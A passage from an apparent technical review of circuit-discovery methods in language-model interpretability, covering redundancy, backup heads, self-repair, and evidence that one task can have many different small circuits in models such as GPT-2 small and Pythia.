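A small circuit can suffice while the model also relies on other parts, as in the imagined model with two identical routes. Suppose each route is a single attention head, A or B, and both signal on the normal prompt. The logit difference is 4 with either head or both, and 0 with neither. A circuit containing only A scores 4, so it is perfectly faithful. Yet removing A from the full model leaves the logit difference at 4, because B still signals.

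When A is removed from both, the model still scores 4 but the circuit scores 0. The completeness test of Wang and colleagues therefore detects that the circuit is missing something, but it doesn't identify B. To find B, the experimenter has to remove parts in combination. GPT-2 small has 12,090 pairs of components and about 528 million pairs of edges, not counting larger sets.

### Corrupting a normal run or restoring a corrupted one

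The arrangement above is an OR gate. In an AND gate, the model needs both heads, so the logit difference is 4 with both and 0 with one or none. The heads' effects can also add, with each head contributing 2. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) call this an ADDER gate in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*.

Experimenters can test a part in two directions. They can corrupt a normal run by inserting the part's activation from the matched prompt. Or they can run the model on the matched prompt and restore the part's normal activation. The two tests give different results for the same head A:

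| Gate | Logit difference when A is corrupted in a normal run | Logit difference when A is restored in a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| AND | falls from 4 to 0 | stays at 0 |
| OR | stays at 4 | rises from 0 to 4 |
| ADDER | falls from 4 to 2 | rises from 0 to 2 |

Corrupting therefore finds the parts of AND and ADDER gates, and restoring finds the parts of OR and ADDER gates. Most search methods use only corruption. Chen and colleagues show that the smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness contains every edge of the AND and ADDER gates but only one edge of each OR gate. So even a perfect search for the smallest faithful circuit will discard backups.

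The search method determines which edges of an OR gate stay in the circuit. A method that removes edges one after another, such as ACDC, drops the first edge it tests and then has to keep the other. EAP scores each edge with all the others intact, so it gives both edges a score of zero and can remove both, leaving a circuit that isn't faithful.

Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 small in both directions and sorted the edges by which search found them. They then removed one or two edges into the same component, 30 times for each component, and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed on IOI. Removing a second edge did little further damage for AND edges but a lot for ADDER edges. Removing one OR edge had little effect, although this partly follows from the sorting, since the corrupting search had already missed those edges. In the IOI circuit, OR gates almost always joined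 edges from heads with the same function, while AND gates usually joined edges from heads with different functions.

Searching in both directions also gave more complete circuits. At equal sizes, from 100 to 5,000 edges, removing these circuits damaged the model more than removing circuits found by corrupting alone, and the two kinds of circuit were about equally faithful. But damage from removal is a weaker test than the one Wang and colleagues proposed. A circuit with only one edge of an AND gate passes the removal test because removing that edge breaks the gate, even though the edge can't do the task alone.

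The method doesn't yet measure how much redundancy a model has. If the corrupting search keeps more edges than the restoring search, some ADDER edges look like AND edges. The mix of gates also changed with the search method. ACDC found nearly equal numbers of all three kinds, while a search method that learns which edges to keep found mostly ADDER edges.

### Backup heads and the hydra effect

The backup name movers in the IOI circuit were an early example of redundancy in a language model. Wang and colleagues suspected the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

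McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a model trained without dropout, a 7-billion-parameter member of DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and compared each layer's direct and total effects. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the logit of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer's output is replaced with its output from a different prompt. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because replacing a layer's output can also disrupt later layers.

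Later layers compensated for the ablation. When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more than before, while the other attention layers barely changed. They named this the hydra effect. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the preferred answer's logit, also lowered it less after the ablation. When middle layers were ablated, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

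Only the first response is evidence of redundancy. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the right answer's logit and a later MLP block responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by just 0.3, although the model has no second route to the answer. The logit also falls by 0.3 if a backup head adds 0.7 when the first head is removed. A single ablation therefore doesn't distinguish the two cases. In Chinchilla, the balance between them shifted with depth. Ablating early layers mainly changed what later attention layers did, but at layer 23 of 32, where compensation tracked the lost effect most closely, nearly all of it came from the MLP blocks. The 70% therefore doesn't measure how much backup the model has.

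Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary text and measured self-repair, which they define as the part of a head's direct effect that the model recovers. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit and ablating it lowers the logit by 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They tested several model families, using a million tokens of text for the smaller models, and focused on the 2% of tokens where each head had the largest direct effect. The models partly compensated for the loss of many later-layer heads. The amount of self-repair varied widely from token to token, and on some tokens removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

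Models don't always repair such losses. Rushing and Nanda remark, though they did not test this systematically, that models don't seem to repair the loss of previous token heads and induction heads. This fits Xu's finding that removing two induction heads from OLMo 1B eliminated nearly all of what little success it had at induction.

### Self-repair without a second route

Some of the repair involves no backup at all. Before a transformer computes its logits, a step called layer normalisation divides the residual stream by a number S, which is proportional to the length of the vector. Removing a head often shortens the vector. The model then divides by a smaller number S′, which amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda give the resulting change, for a head with no other parts after it, as

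change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, the removed head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so the 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda found that in one head of Pythia 160M, S/S′ was above 1 on 91% of the selected tokens when they inserted activations from other text, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. The choice of ablation therefore changes how redundant a model appears. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, and they call this figure directional. They also describe it as up to about 30% of self-repair, which is a different quantity. For example, if a model repairs 60% of a direct effect and rescaling makes up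 for 30% of the direct effect, rescaling accounts for half of the self-repair.

Rescaling matters less for most circuit studies because they use the difference between two logits. It multiplies both logits by the same factor, so when the difference is 3.5, the 2% change restores only 0.07.

Reduced suppression by MLP neurons accounts for another part of the repair. In Llama 7B, the most responsive neuron in the last MLP block made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons involved change from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia 160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens. An experimenter therefore can't complete the circuit by adding a fixed list of repairing neurons.

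Rushing and Nanda argue that partial repair does limited harm to circuit searches, because a few parts matter so much more than the rest that they stand out even when ablation understates their effect. This argument is persuasive when the model recovers half of a large effect. They accept that it fails when repair is complete, or when repair affects some parts much more than others, and the IOI circuit is such a case.

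### Searching for sets of parts

If the experimenter already knows some of the main parts, a backup is fairly easy to find. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks components by how much their ablation effect grows after the main parts are gone:

growth = damage from removing B once A is gone − damage from removing B alone

This difference is 4 − 0 = 4 in the OR gate, 0 in the ADDER gate and −4 in the AND gate. For a head unrelated to the task, it is 0 − 0 = 0, although that head and the OR-gate head look equally useless in the intact model. On IOI, the method recovered the known backup heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* also reports tests on eight models from outside the GPT-2 family.

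In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) wanted a method that doesn't require identifying the main parts in advance. They start from a standard example in the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Her throw caused the break, but removing it would not have saved the bottle, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle instead. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hits the bottle, then removing Suzy's throw does save the bottle.

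For a language model, this means corrupting one component while fixing some later ones at their values from the normal run, so that the later ones can't compensate. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the fixed components witnesses and average over many choices of them. In the IOI circuit, corrupting the name movers alone had an effect of 0.14, compared with 0.74 for the backups, so a ranking by single effects would put the backups first. With witnesses, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

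Fixing witnesses works when B signals only after A is removed. It doesn't help with the OR gate at the start of this section, where both heads signal on the normal prompt. Fixing B at its normal value leaves it signalling, so removing A still changes nothing, and the experimenter has to corrupt both heads together to see an effect.

JuntaLearner, the search method of Vaidyanathan and colleagues, does this by testing sets of attention heads. It gives each head a trainable score, draws sets that favour high-scoring heads, corrupts all the heads in a set together, and adjusts the scores according to the damage. In GPT-2 small, the sets shrink from 20 heads to one as the method trains the scores. Large sets can reveal damage that appears only when several heads fail together, and small sets help to isolate the heads that matter.

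They also score circuits by more than faithfulness. Their removal measure, kill, is the damage from corrupting the circuit, as a share of the damage from corrupting all the candidate heads. In the OR gate, the circuit containing only A has a faithfulness of 1 and a kill of 0. Their specificity measure, net, subtracts the average damage to other tasks:

net = min(1, kill) − average over other tasks of max(0, kill on that task)

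If removing a circuit destroys 90% of the target behaviour and 20%, 40%, 0% and 0% of four others, its kill is 0.90. Its net is the kill minus the average loss on the other four, or 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75. A circuit full of heads that every task needs could have a high kill but a net near zero.

To summarise each curve, they propose the circuit recognition score, or CRS. It caps every value at 1 and averages over circuit size on a logarithmic scale, so the step from 1% to 2% of the heads counts as much as the step from 25% to 50%. The table gives average CRS values for five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with attention heads as the only candidates:

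| Search method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task and measure | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Corrupting each head alone | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG, ranked by signed score | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

Taking interactions into account seems to help only slightly here. With one setting per model, JuntaLearner scores only 0.01 higher than corrupting each head alone on two measures and the same on the third. The first row has an advantage because Vaidyanathan and colleagues chose its settings using the same scores that the table reports. Training on shrinking sets did better than training on single heads throughout, but fixing all the eligible witnesses lowered all three scores in GPT-2 and Llama. In Qwen it raised net and lowered the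 other two. The reversal in the IOI circuit is a clear example of the problem, but doesn't show that the problem distorts most circuits this badly.

The comparison with Matryoshka Attribution bears more directly on whether the model depends on a sufficient circuit. The heads that best carry a behaviour alone are often not those that do the most damage when corrupted. Matryoshka Attribution learns which parts to keep while corrupting the rest, whereas JuntaLearner learns which parts to corrupt. Matryoshka Attribution scored higher on faithfulness in 8 of the 15 combinations of task and model, but JuntaLearner, with a single setting, scored higher on kill in 12 and on net in 13.

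### The objection to CPR

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also object to CPR because it can give high scores to circuits that work only at large sizes and then overshoot the full model's performance. They compare two faithfulness curves for subject-verb agreement in Qwen3 1.7B. One recovers the behaviour from the smallest circuit sizes onwards. The other stays at zero until the circuit includes about 1% of the heads, then rises above 1. CPR is higher for the late curve (1.01 against 0.94), while CRS is higher for the early one (0.76 against 0.59).

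Of the objection's two complaints, only the one about overshooting is specific to CPR. CMD penalises overshooting, but like CPR it gives the smallest circuits very little weight, so it also narrowly prefers the late curve here, at 0.05 against 0.06. Overshooting is the bigger problem on the MIB benchmark. Matryoshka Attribution had a higher total CPR than JuntaLearner over the benchmark's twelve combinations of task and model, mostly because of overshoot. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also summed 1 − CMD over these combinations, where perfect circuits would total 12. JuntaLearner scored 9.1 and Matryoshka Attribution scored 1.0.

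CRS doesn't fully solve this either. Because it caps faithfulness at 1, a circuit that produces 1.4 times the model's behaviour scores as well as one that matches it. On the benchmark, CRS even gave a higher score to the overshooting circuits of Matryoshka Attribution for faithfulness, because their average curve rose earlier. CRS is useful for measuring how soon a small circuit suffices, while CMD is better for checking whether the circuit behaves like the model.

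### Twenty neurons in a sparse transformer

Tests that keep a circuit and tests that remove it can also give different impressions in a model built to be easy to interpret. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on simple children's stories. Each MLP block has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight with the highest activations can act on any one token. This limit pushes each neuron to specialise, so researchers can read a circuit as a list of recognisable concepts.

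Researchers searched for a separate circuit of MLP neurons for each of 16 prompts, using zero ablation and leaving the attention heads on. For "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", eleven neurons gave "eat" 95% of the probability it has in the full model. With 20 of the model's 40,960 neurons per prompt, this figure averaged 101%.

Korznikov and colleagues then removed the same neurons from the full model and measured how much of the answer's probability remained. They call this share "completeness", and its ideal value is 0. It is a removal test, like kill, and differs from the completeness test of Wang and colleagues. The median was 0.12, but "door" scored 0.71 and "mirror" 0.63. They conclude that these models have redundant pathways on some prompts.

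The size of the effect depends on the scale. A model that starts at 99.9% can lose a lot of its preference for an answer and still give it a high probability. Log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), show such losses more clearly. The last two columns here are calculated from the published figures:

| Answer | Circuit's share of the model's probability | Probability in the full model | Probability after removing the 20 neurons | Fall in log-odds |
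|---|---|---|---|---|
| better | 1.00 | 99.7% | 0.3% | 11.6 |
| eat | 1.01 | 98.3% | 14.0% | 5.9 |
| mirror | 1.00 | 99.9% | 62.4% | 6.4 |
| read | 0.98 | 88.8% | 33.6% | 2.8 |

When the circuit is removed, "mirror" keeps a much larger share of its probability than "eat" does, but its log-odds fall slightly more. The model clearly has other support for "mirror", since it still assigns the word a probability of 62% without the circuit, but the share of probability that remains is a poor guide to which prompt has more redundancy. "Read" is a more convincing case of a circuit that suffices while the model depends on it only moderately.

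Some of the missing support came from neurons further down the ranking. For "door", extending the circuit from 20 to 49 neurons reduced the share that survived removal from 0.71 to 0.02. For "mirror" and "read", the share stayed above 0.2 even with 50 neurons. These results show that the problem can occur even when the units are easy to interpret. Because they come from 16 short prompts in a very small model, they don't show how often it occurs in large models.

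### Does a dormant backup belong to the computation?

One view is that a circuit should explain how the model produced its answer, and an inactive head played no part in that. McGrath and colleagues add that the hydra effect protects the model from a kind of damage that never occurs in use, so it is puzzling that the model has this ability. Rushing and Nanda warn that ablation can put a model into states that no input would produce. What looks like a backup may therefore be a side effect of the ablation, as it is when layer normalisation causes it.

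The opposing view is that the computation itself keeps a backup head inactive. Rushing and Nanda report that the backup name movers copy names on other kinds of text. When they gave these heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began to copy names on IOI prompts too. This suggests that the two groups do the same job, and that the later group is inactive because the earlier one has already done it.

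Rushing and Nanda tentatively connect this with the iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that the residual stream contains a draft of the answer and many layers correct whatever errors remain in it. If an early head makes a correction, little is left for later heads to correct, and if it fails, one of them makes the correction instead. In support, they found heads that write less when their own output is added to their input. Against it, they point to serial mechanisms such as the S-inhibition heads, whose output is useful only to particular later heads.

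Which view is right depends on what the circuit is for. An explanation of one answer can leave out a head that contributed nothing to it. Someone who wants to disable a behaviour, or to predict what the model will do on a slightly different prompt, needs to include that head. So does anyone who claims that a whole task depends on a few heads, because a head that contributes nothing on one prompt may do the copying on another.

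Ablating only the backup can't show whether it is dormant. In the opening example, removing B has no effect even though B signals on every normal prompt, and removing a truly silent backup has no effect either. To tell the two cases apart, the experimenter has to look at what the head writes during a normal run. The IOI backups may not be entirely silent, since corrupting them alone had an effect of 0.74. But that figure isn't conclusive, because the activations inserted from the matched prompt could themselves have pushed the model towards the wrong name.

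## Can one task have many different small circuits?

A single trained model can have many different small circuits for one task, at least if a circuit only has to choose the right one of two answers. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, describe two circuits for IOI in GPT-2 small that both answer every prompt correctly, although they share only 4.1% of their combined edges. (This is a different team from the Chen and colleagues who sorted edges into AND, OR and ADDER gates.)

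They present this as evidence against the "functional anisotropy hypothesis", their name for the assumption that each ability of a model has a unique or nearly unique mechanism. They believe their circuits are all active in a normal run, unlike backup heads and the hydra effect, which appear only after an experimenter damages the model. If they are right, the size and layers of a published circuit describe one of many possible circuits, and we may learn little from them about the others.

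### A search that avoids its earlier result

Chen and colleagues build on DiscoGP, a search method that learns which edges to keep. Each edge e has a trainable number l(e), which the S-shaped function σ turns into a value between 0 and 1, roughly the chance of keeping the edge. The search adjusts these numbers to reduce three things together: wrong answers, the number of edges kept, and the complement's ability to do the task. Once they have a first circuit R, they add a fourth penalty:

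overlap penalty = (1 / number of edges in the model) · sum over edges e in R of σ(l(e))

The search now penalises edges from the earlier circuit more than other edges. If an earlier edge and a new one do the same job, the search should choose the new one. If an earlier edge has no substitute, the search should keep it, because dropping it would cause wrong answers, which the search penalises more heavily than the edge.

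DiscoGP uses zero ablation, and Chen and colleagues use the word "sheaf" for a circuit that can do the task in this condition. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the right name gets a higher probability than the other name, so guessing would score 50%. Their two IOI circuits had these results:

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of the model's edges | 3.56% | 3.97% |
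| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of its complement | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two circuits share 96 edges out of a combined 2,351. Chen and colleagues call this close to the overlap expected by chance. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, so the real overlap is about twice the chance level.

The last row of the table counts against the idea that A and B are independent routes. A's complement contains 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges, so if B could work independently of A, we would expect the complement to do the task. Instead, it does slightly worse than guessing. Either B needs some of the 96 edges it shares with A, or the other 30,000 edges in the complement push the model towards the wrong name once A is removed. In the OR gate, by contrast, removing one head left the other working.

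The circuits overlap more in their components than in their edges. Circuit A uses 68% of the model's components and circuit B uses 73%, and 64% of the components that appear in either circuit appear in both. The two circuits therefore differ mainly in how they connect the components. Both are small by the usual measure, with under 4% of the edges, but each uses more than two thirds of the components.

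The circuits also differ in how their edges are distributed across layers. The number of edges entering the MLP blocks differs sharply in the middle layers, and the few edges that the circuits share are mostly in the early layers. For a set of grammar tasks, one circuit's attention edges peaked around layers 6 and 7, while the other's were spread more evenly, with more in the late layers. A researcher who had only one of these circuits could easily conclude, wrongly, that its distribution across layers was that of the whole model.

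### What twenty circuits have in common

Chen and colleagues then ran the search 20 times for each task, with and without the overlap penalty. Without it, the runs differed only in their random starting points. The IOI results were:

| | Random starts only | With the overlap penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average edges per circuit | 987 | 929 |
| Average accuracy | 99.95% | 99.59% |
| Edges in at least one circuit | 6,560 | 7,382 |
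| Edges in all twenty | 20 | 11 |

They argue that repeated searches don't converge on a common core, because the 11 edges shared by all the circuits are only 0.15% of the edges used in any of them. But this percentage would fall with more runs even if every circuit contained the same mechanism plus a different set of unnecessary edges. Twenty random circuits of the same size would almost certainly have no edge in common and would together cover about 14,300 edges, nearly twice as many as the real circuits did.

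Chen and colleagues also tested the 11 shared edges alone, under zero ablation, and found an accuracy above 90%. When they removed three of these edges from the circuits found with the penalty, average accuracy fell to 52.3%, close to guessing. When they excluded those three edges from the search, DiscoGP couldn't find an IOI circuit with an accuracy above 80%.

These results suggest that the twenty circuits are much less independent than their overlap implies. All of them contain the same three edges and, on average, fail without those edges. The other edges, about 920 per circuit, raise accuracy by less than ten percentage points. Some of them probably help with difficult prompts, while others may remain only because the sparsity penalty was too weak to remove them. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues suggest that the extra edges may be partly noise and the shared ones close to indispensable.

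Circuits for other tasks also overlapped little. For the grammar tasks and a task about documenting Python functions, pairs of circuits had accuracies of 91% or more and shared 5% to 11% of their combined edges. Without the penalty, pairs for the same tasks shared about 20% to 26%. The results in Pythia 160M are less convincing, because its twenty IOI circuits averaged only 80% accuracy.

### Three edges and a head that opposes the answer

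To find the smallest circuit that still worked, Chen and colleagues searched the 11 shared edges exhaustively. The result was three edges in a single chain:

starting vectors → first MLP block → head 7 in layer 10 → logits

The second edge enters only the input that determines what the head copies. The chain chooses the right name for 86.7% of prompts when it is run alone under zero ablation.

Head 10.7 is surprising here because it normally works against the right answer in the intact model, as one of the two negative name movers in the IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues. Chen and colleagues do not discuss this role, but the wiring suggests how such a head could still produce the right answer.

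The two inputs that determine where the head attends are zero at every position, so the head should attend equally to every word in the prompt and output an average over them. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", this average counts "John" twice and "Mary" once. Because the head lowers the logits of the names it copies, it should lower "John" more. If each mention lowers a name's logit by 0.5, "John" drops by 1.0 and "Mary" by 0.5, so the circuit's logit for "Mary" is 0.5 higher.

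This explanation is inferred from the wiring and the head's known role, and nobody seems to have tested it. One could test it by examining the head's attention within the three-edge circuit, or by adding a second mention of "Mary" to the prompt, which should remove most of the circuit's preference if the explanation is correct.

If the explanation is right, the three-edge circuit counts names and ignores their order, whereas the intact model uses other heads to promote "Mary". The circuit would then be a good example of edges that can do the task in a different way from the intact model. It would probably score lower under interchange ablation, because the head's attention would come from the matched prompt.

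Chen and colleagues also removed the three edges from the full model, leaving all its other edges in place:

| Edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100.0% |
| Starting vectors → first MLP block | 99.9% |
| First MLP block → head 10.7 | 99.9% |
| Head 10.7 → logits | 99.8% |
| The last two | 31.6% |
| The first and the last | 31.4% |
| The first two | 31.3% |
| All three | 31.2% |

They conclude that no single edge is indispensable. This is true of the full model, if the numbers are right, but not of the three-edge circuit, because removing any one of its edges disconnects the words from the logits.

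A chain seems unlikely to produce this table. Removing any one edge breaks the chain, so removing a second should do no further damage. Accuracy should therefore fall after one removal if the model depended on the chain, or stay high after two or three if it had another route. The table instead looks like the result for three parts of which any two are enough.

Side effects of the removals might explain some rows. The first MLP block feeds almost every later component, so cutting its input could make the model more vulnerable to a second cut. But this doesn't explain the row where the last two edges are missing, because both belong to head 10.7.

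In both that row and the one where only the edge into the head is missing, the head sends the same altered output to the later components. The rows differ only in whether this output also reaches the logits directly. According to the table, blocking this direct path lowers accuracy from 99.9% to 31.6% when the output is altered, but by only 0.2 points when it is normal. This would mean that the model depends on the altered output far more than on the normal one.

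The low scores are also well below 50%, so the damaged model ranks the wrong name above the right one on more than two thirds of the prompts. A loss of information alone would bring accuracy closer to 50%. The logit differences for each row would make the pattern easier to interpret, and someone could get them by rerunning the test with the public code. Until then, the table is weak evidence about whether the three edges are necessary.

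As further evidence, Chen and colleagues split IOI into its two templates and searched for a circuit in each with the three edges forbidden. For both templates, they found circuits that performed well with less than 3.5% of the edges. However, each template alone is an easier task, because the correct name is always the first in the sentence in one template and always the second in the other. A circuit could therefore choose a name by its position without detecting which name occurs twice. Mixing the templates removes this shortcut, and the search on the mixed task failed without the three edges.

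### When only the answer has to be right

The standard that a circuit must meet strongly affects how many separate circuits a model has. Suppose ten parts of a model each add 0.4 to the logit difference, for a total of 4.0, and the difference is zero when all ten are ablated. Any one part alone gives a difference of 0.4, which is enough to choose the right answer. Measured by accuracy, the model therefore has ten separate circuits of size one, each with a perfect score. A circuit with a faithfulness of 0.9 needs a difference of 3.6, or nine parts, so any two such circuits overlap.

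| Standard | Parts needed | Circuits of that size | Can two circuits have no part in common? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | 10 | Yes |
| Faithfulness of at least 0.5 | 5 | 252 | Yes |
| Faithfulness of at least 0.9 | 9 | 10 | No, any two share eight parts |
| Faithfulness of 1 | 10 | 1 | Only one circuit exists |

Every row describes the same model, which uses all ten parts on every prompt, so reporting a one-part circuit would greatly exaggerate how concentrated the computation is. Reporting ten different mechanisms would also be misleading, because the effects of the ten parts add up. When effects add and none is negative, two circuits that share no parts can't both have a faithfulness above 0.5. Both can exceed 0.5 when either circuit is enough alone, as in an OR gate, or when other parts of the model lower the score.

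Chen and colleagues offer a mathematical argument that tasks will generally have several circuits. It uses the same slack between getting the answer right and matching the model, and has four steps:

1. Each part has a separate effect on the logits, and a circuit's effect is approximately the sum of the effects of its parts.
2. We can divide the range of possible effects into boxes of width δ. If there are more circuits than boxes, at least two circuits must fall into the same box, so their effects differ by at most δ on every prompt.
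3. If there are enough circuits per box, some box must contain two circuits with little overlap.
4. If the right answer leads by a margin γ and no logit changes by as much as γ/2, the answer stays the same.

In the ten-part model the margin is 4.0, so each logit can change by almost 2.0. A circuit can therefore lose nearly the whole margin and still count as correct.

For the second step, the number of circuits with s parts has to exceed

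(2sB/δ + 1)^D

where 2sB/δ is rounded up to a whole number, B is the largest effect that one part can have, and D is the number of outputs that must match over all the prompts. The proof treats each component's output as one part, which gives 156 parts in GPT-2 small. There are about 1.8 × 10^15 ways to choose ten of them. If B and δ are both 0.4 and each prompt has one output, the logit difference, the number of boxes is 21^D. This is less than the number of circuits for up to 11 prompts but not for 12. Prompts for one task tend to have similar effects, so matching circuits may be much more common than this worst case suggests, but the proof doesn't guarantee them for a test set of ordinary size.

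A more serious gap is that two circuits can match each other without either matching the model, since two circuits that both fail could fall into the same box. The proof avoids this by assuming that every circuit it considers keeps the logits close to the full model's. The theorem also assumes that two sets of edges with little overlap have matching effects. It therefore explains how a task could have several circuits, but the evidence that real tasks do comes from the experiments.

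One of these experiments supports the ten-part account. Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning, another method that learns which edges to keep, with two training objectives. One rewarded only the right choice of answer. The other required the circuit to match the model's full distribution over next tokens, as measured by the KL divergence. Both used interchange ablation. For IOI, the results were:

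| | Right answer only | Full distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Average edges per circuit | 320 | 499 |
| Average accuracy | 98.7% | 97.0% |
| Edges in every circuit | 35 | 226 |
| Lowest overlap between two circuits | 0.064 | 0.340 |

With the stricter objective, 45% of an average circuit's edges appeared in every run, compared with 11% before. In the Python task, the lowest overlap rose from 0.109 to 0.344.

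Chen and colleagues think that the stricter objective keeps edges that maintain the model's overall output but have little to do with the task. This may explain some of the increase in overlap. For example, a circuit that matches the full distribution has to make a name more likely than a verb, and the same edges may do this in every run. But the circuit also has to reproduce how strongly the model favours "Mary", which isn't required when only the choice counts, and this could increase the overlap too. The overlap figures don't separate these explanations. Even with the stricter objective, two circuits could differ in two thirds of their combined edges, so the choice of objective accounts for only part of the variety.

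The search procedure adds more variety. Chen and colleagues ran ACDC repeatedly, changing only the order in which it visited the heads within each layer. With interchange ablation, the circuits averaged 353 edges, of which 174 appeared in every run. With zero ablation and the same threshold, they averaged 2,195 edges, of which 302 appeared in every run. Changing the visiting order doesn't change the model, so at least this part of the variety comes from the search.

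### Different wiring around the same heads

Two different circuits may carry out the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this on a copying task. The model reads five words, a target word and ten other words, then the first five again, and must predict the target. The researchers made four versions of the task that differed in how common the words were, from rare to common, and a fifth that mixed them. They used ACDC to extract three circuits per version from each of five Pythia models, 75 in total.

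In Pythia 1.4B, the largest model, two circuits for the same version of the task shared an average of 38.5% of their combined edges, compared with 36.6% for circuits for different versions. Circuits for rare words were somewhat larger. Someone comparing only the edges might conclude that the model has specialised mechanisms for rare and common words.

To check, the researchers took the edges shared by all five versions' circuits and added the edges unique to one version. In Pythia 1.4B, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that version and by 73 on the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised it by only 1 point. The supposedly specialised edges therefore helped with words of any frequency. They were also unstable, with only about 1% appearing in all three circuits for their version.

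The next table compares two definitions of a shared core. The strict core contains the edges found in all five versions, and the majority core contains the edges found in at least three. The last column shows how much the majority core narrows the accuracy gap between the strict core and the full circuit, as a share of that gap.

| Model | Accuracy of the full circuit | Accuracy of the strict core | Gap closed by the majority core |
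|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 42% | 30% | 99% |
| Pythia 160M | 92% | 62% | 101% |
| Pythia 410M | 96% | 51% | 101% |
| Pythia 1B | 93% | 42% | 105% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 88% | 12% | 106% |

The majority core works at least as well as the individual circuits in the four larger models. The study excludes the smallest model from this claim because it does the task badly even when intact. The strict core performs worse as the models grow, as we would expect if larger models have more interchangeable edges. If every circuit needs one of two equivalent edges, and some include only the first while others include only the second, the strict core will contain neither.

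A majority core may still be almost as large as a circuit. In a second experiment with subject-verb agreement, the majority cores had 28 to 367 edges, while the circuits in the five models averaged 30 to 386. The majority vote therefore seems to remove edges that vary by chance and produce one good circuit, rather than reveal a much smaller mechanism inside all the circuits.

These results also depend on the ablation method. With mean ablation, the strict core fails almost completely in the three largest models. With zero ablation, the full circuits also fail in these models, with accuracies below 1%. The researchers extracted the circuits with interchange ablation, so the circuits may lack edges that supply constant background signals. The circuits of Chen and colleagues had to supply those signals themselves, which may be one reason they contain so many varied edges.

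The case for a single mechanism is stronger at the level of heads. In Pythia 1.4B, the researchers identified 25 heads that attend from the last position to the word the model should copy, and all 25 belong to the strict core. The edges unique to one version more often involve heads with diffuse attention or heads that attend to the start of the text. Keeping every outgoing edge of each component in the strict core raises the core's accuracy in this model from 12% to 97%. This larger circuit includes many edges the search had rejected, so the test is no longer the same, but the result suggests that the circuits share most of the important components. The two IOI circuits of Chen and colleagues similarly share 64% of their components but only 4% of their edges.

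The researchers also swapped the residual stream at the last position between prompts with rare and common words. In the four larger models, the answer followed the inserted activations in at least 94% of cases. However, the swaps worked best in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24 in Pythia 410M, which weakens this result as evidence for a shared mechanism. By that point the stream may already contain the answer, in which case the swap would succeed however the model had computed it.

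A further experiment shows that the same tests can detect different mechanisms when they exist. The researchers trained small transformers to either copy a word from the prompt or recall an answer from a memorised table, depending on a cue at the start. Ablating the attention heads in the later layers stopped copying, while ablating the MLP blocks there damaged recall. In the six models that passed this check, circuits for the two rules shared 21% of their combined edges. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit for the other. Overlap was therefore low whether there was one mechanism or two, and only testing each circuit on the other condition distinguished the cases.

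### Groups of neurons that can change an answer

Researchers also find alternative circuits when they look for parts that can *change* an answer instead of parts that produce it. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) studies questions that require two facts, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. To answer "Scar", the model first needs to identify the main character, Simba.

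For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons and replaced their activations at the last position with those from the simpler question about the main character. This reversed the model's preference in favour of "Simba" for 10 of 11 questions in Qwen3 1.7B, 10 of 11 in Llama 3.2 1B and 8 of 10 in Gemma 3 1B. Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never did. A group of 12 has only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test all of them.

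The full group was rarely necessary. For the Lion King question, the smallest subset that reversed the preference had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. For other questions, a single neuron was sometimes enough. Two subsets with no neurons in common could each reverse the preference on 3 of the 10 questions in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma, counting only questions where the full group reversed it.

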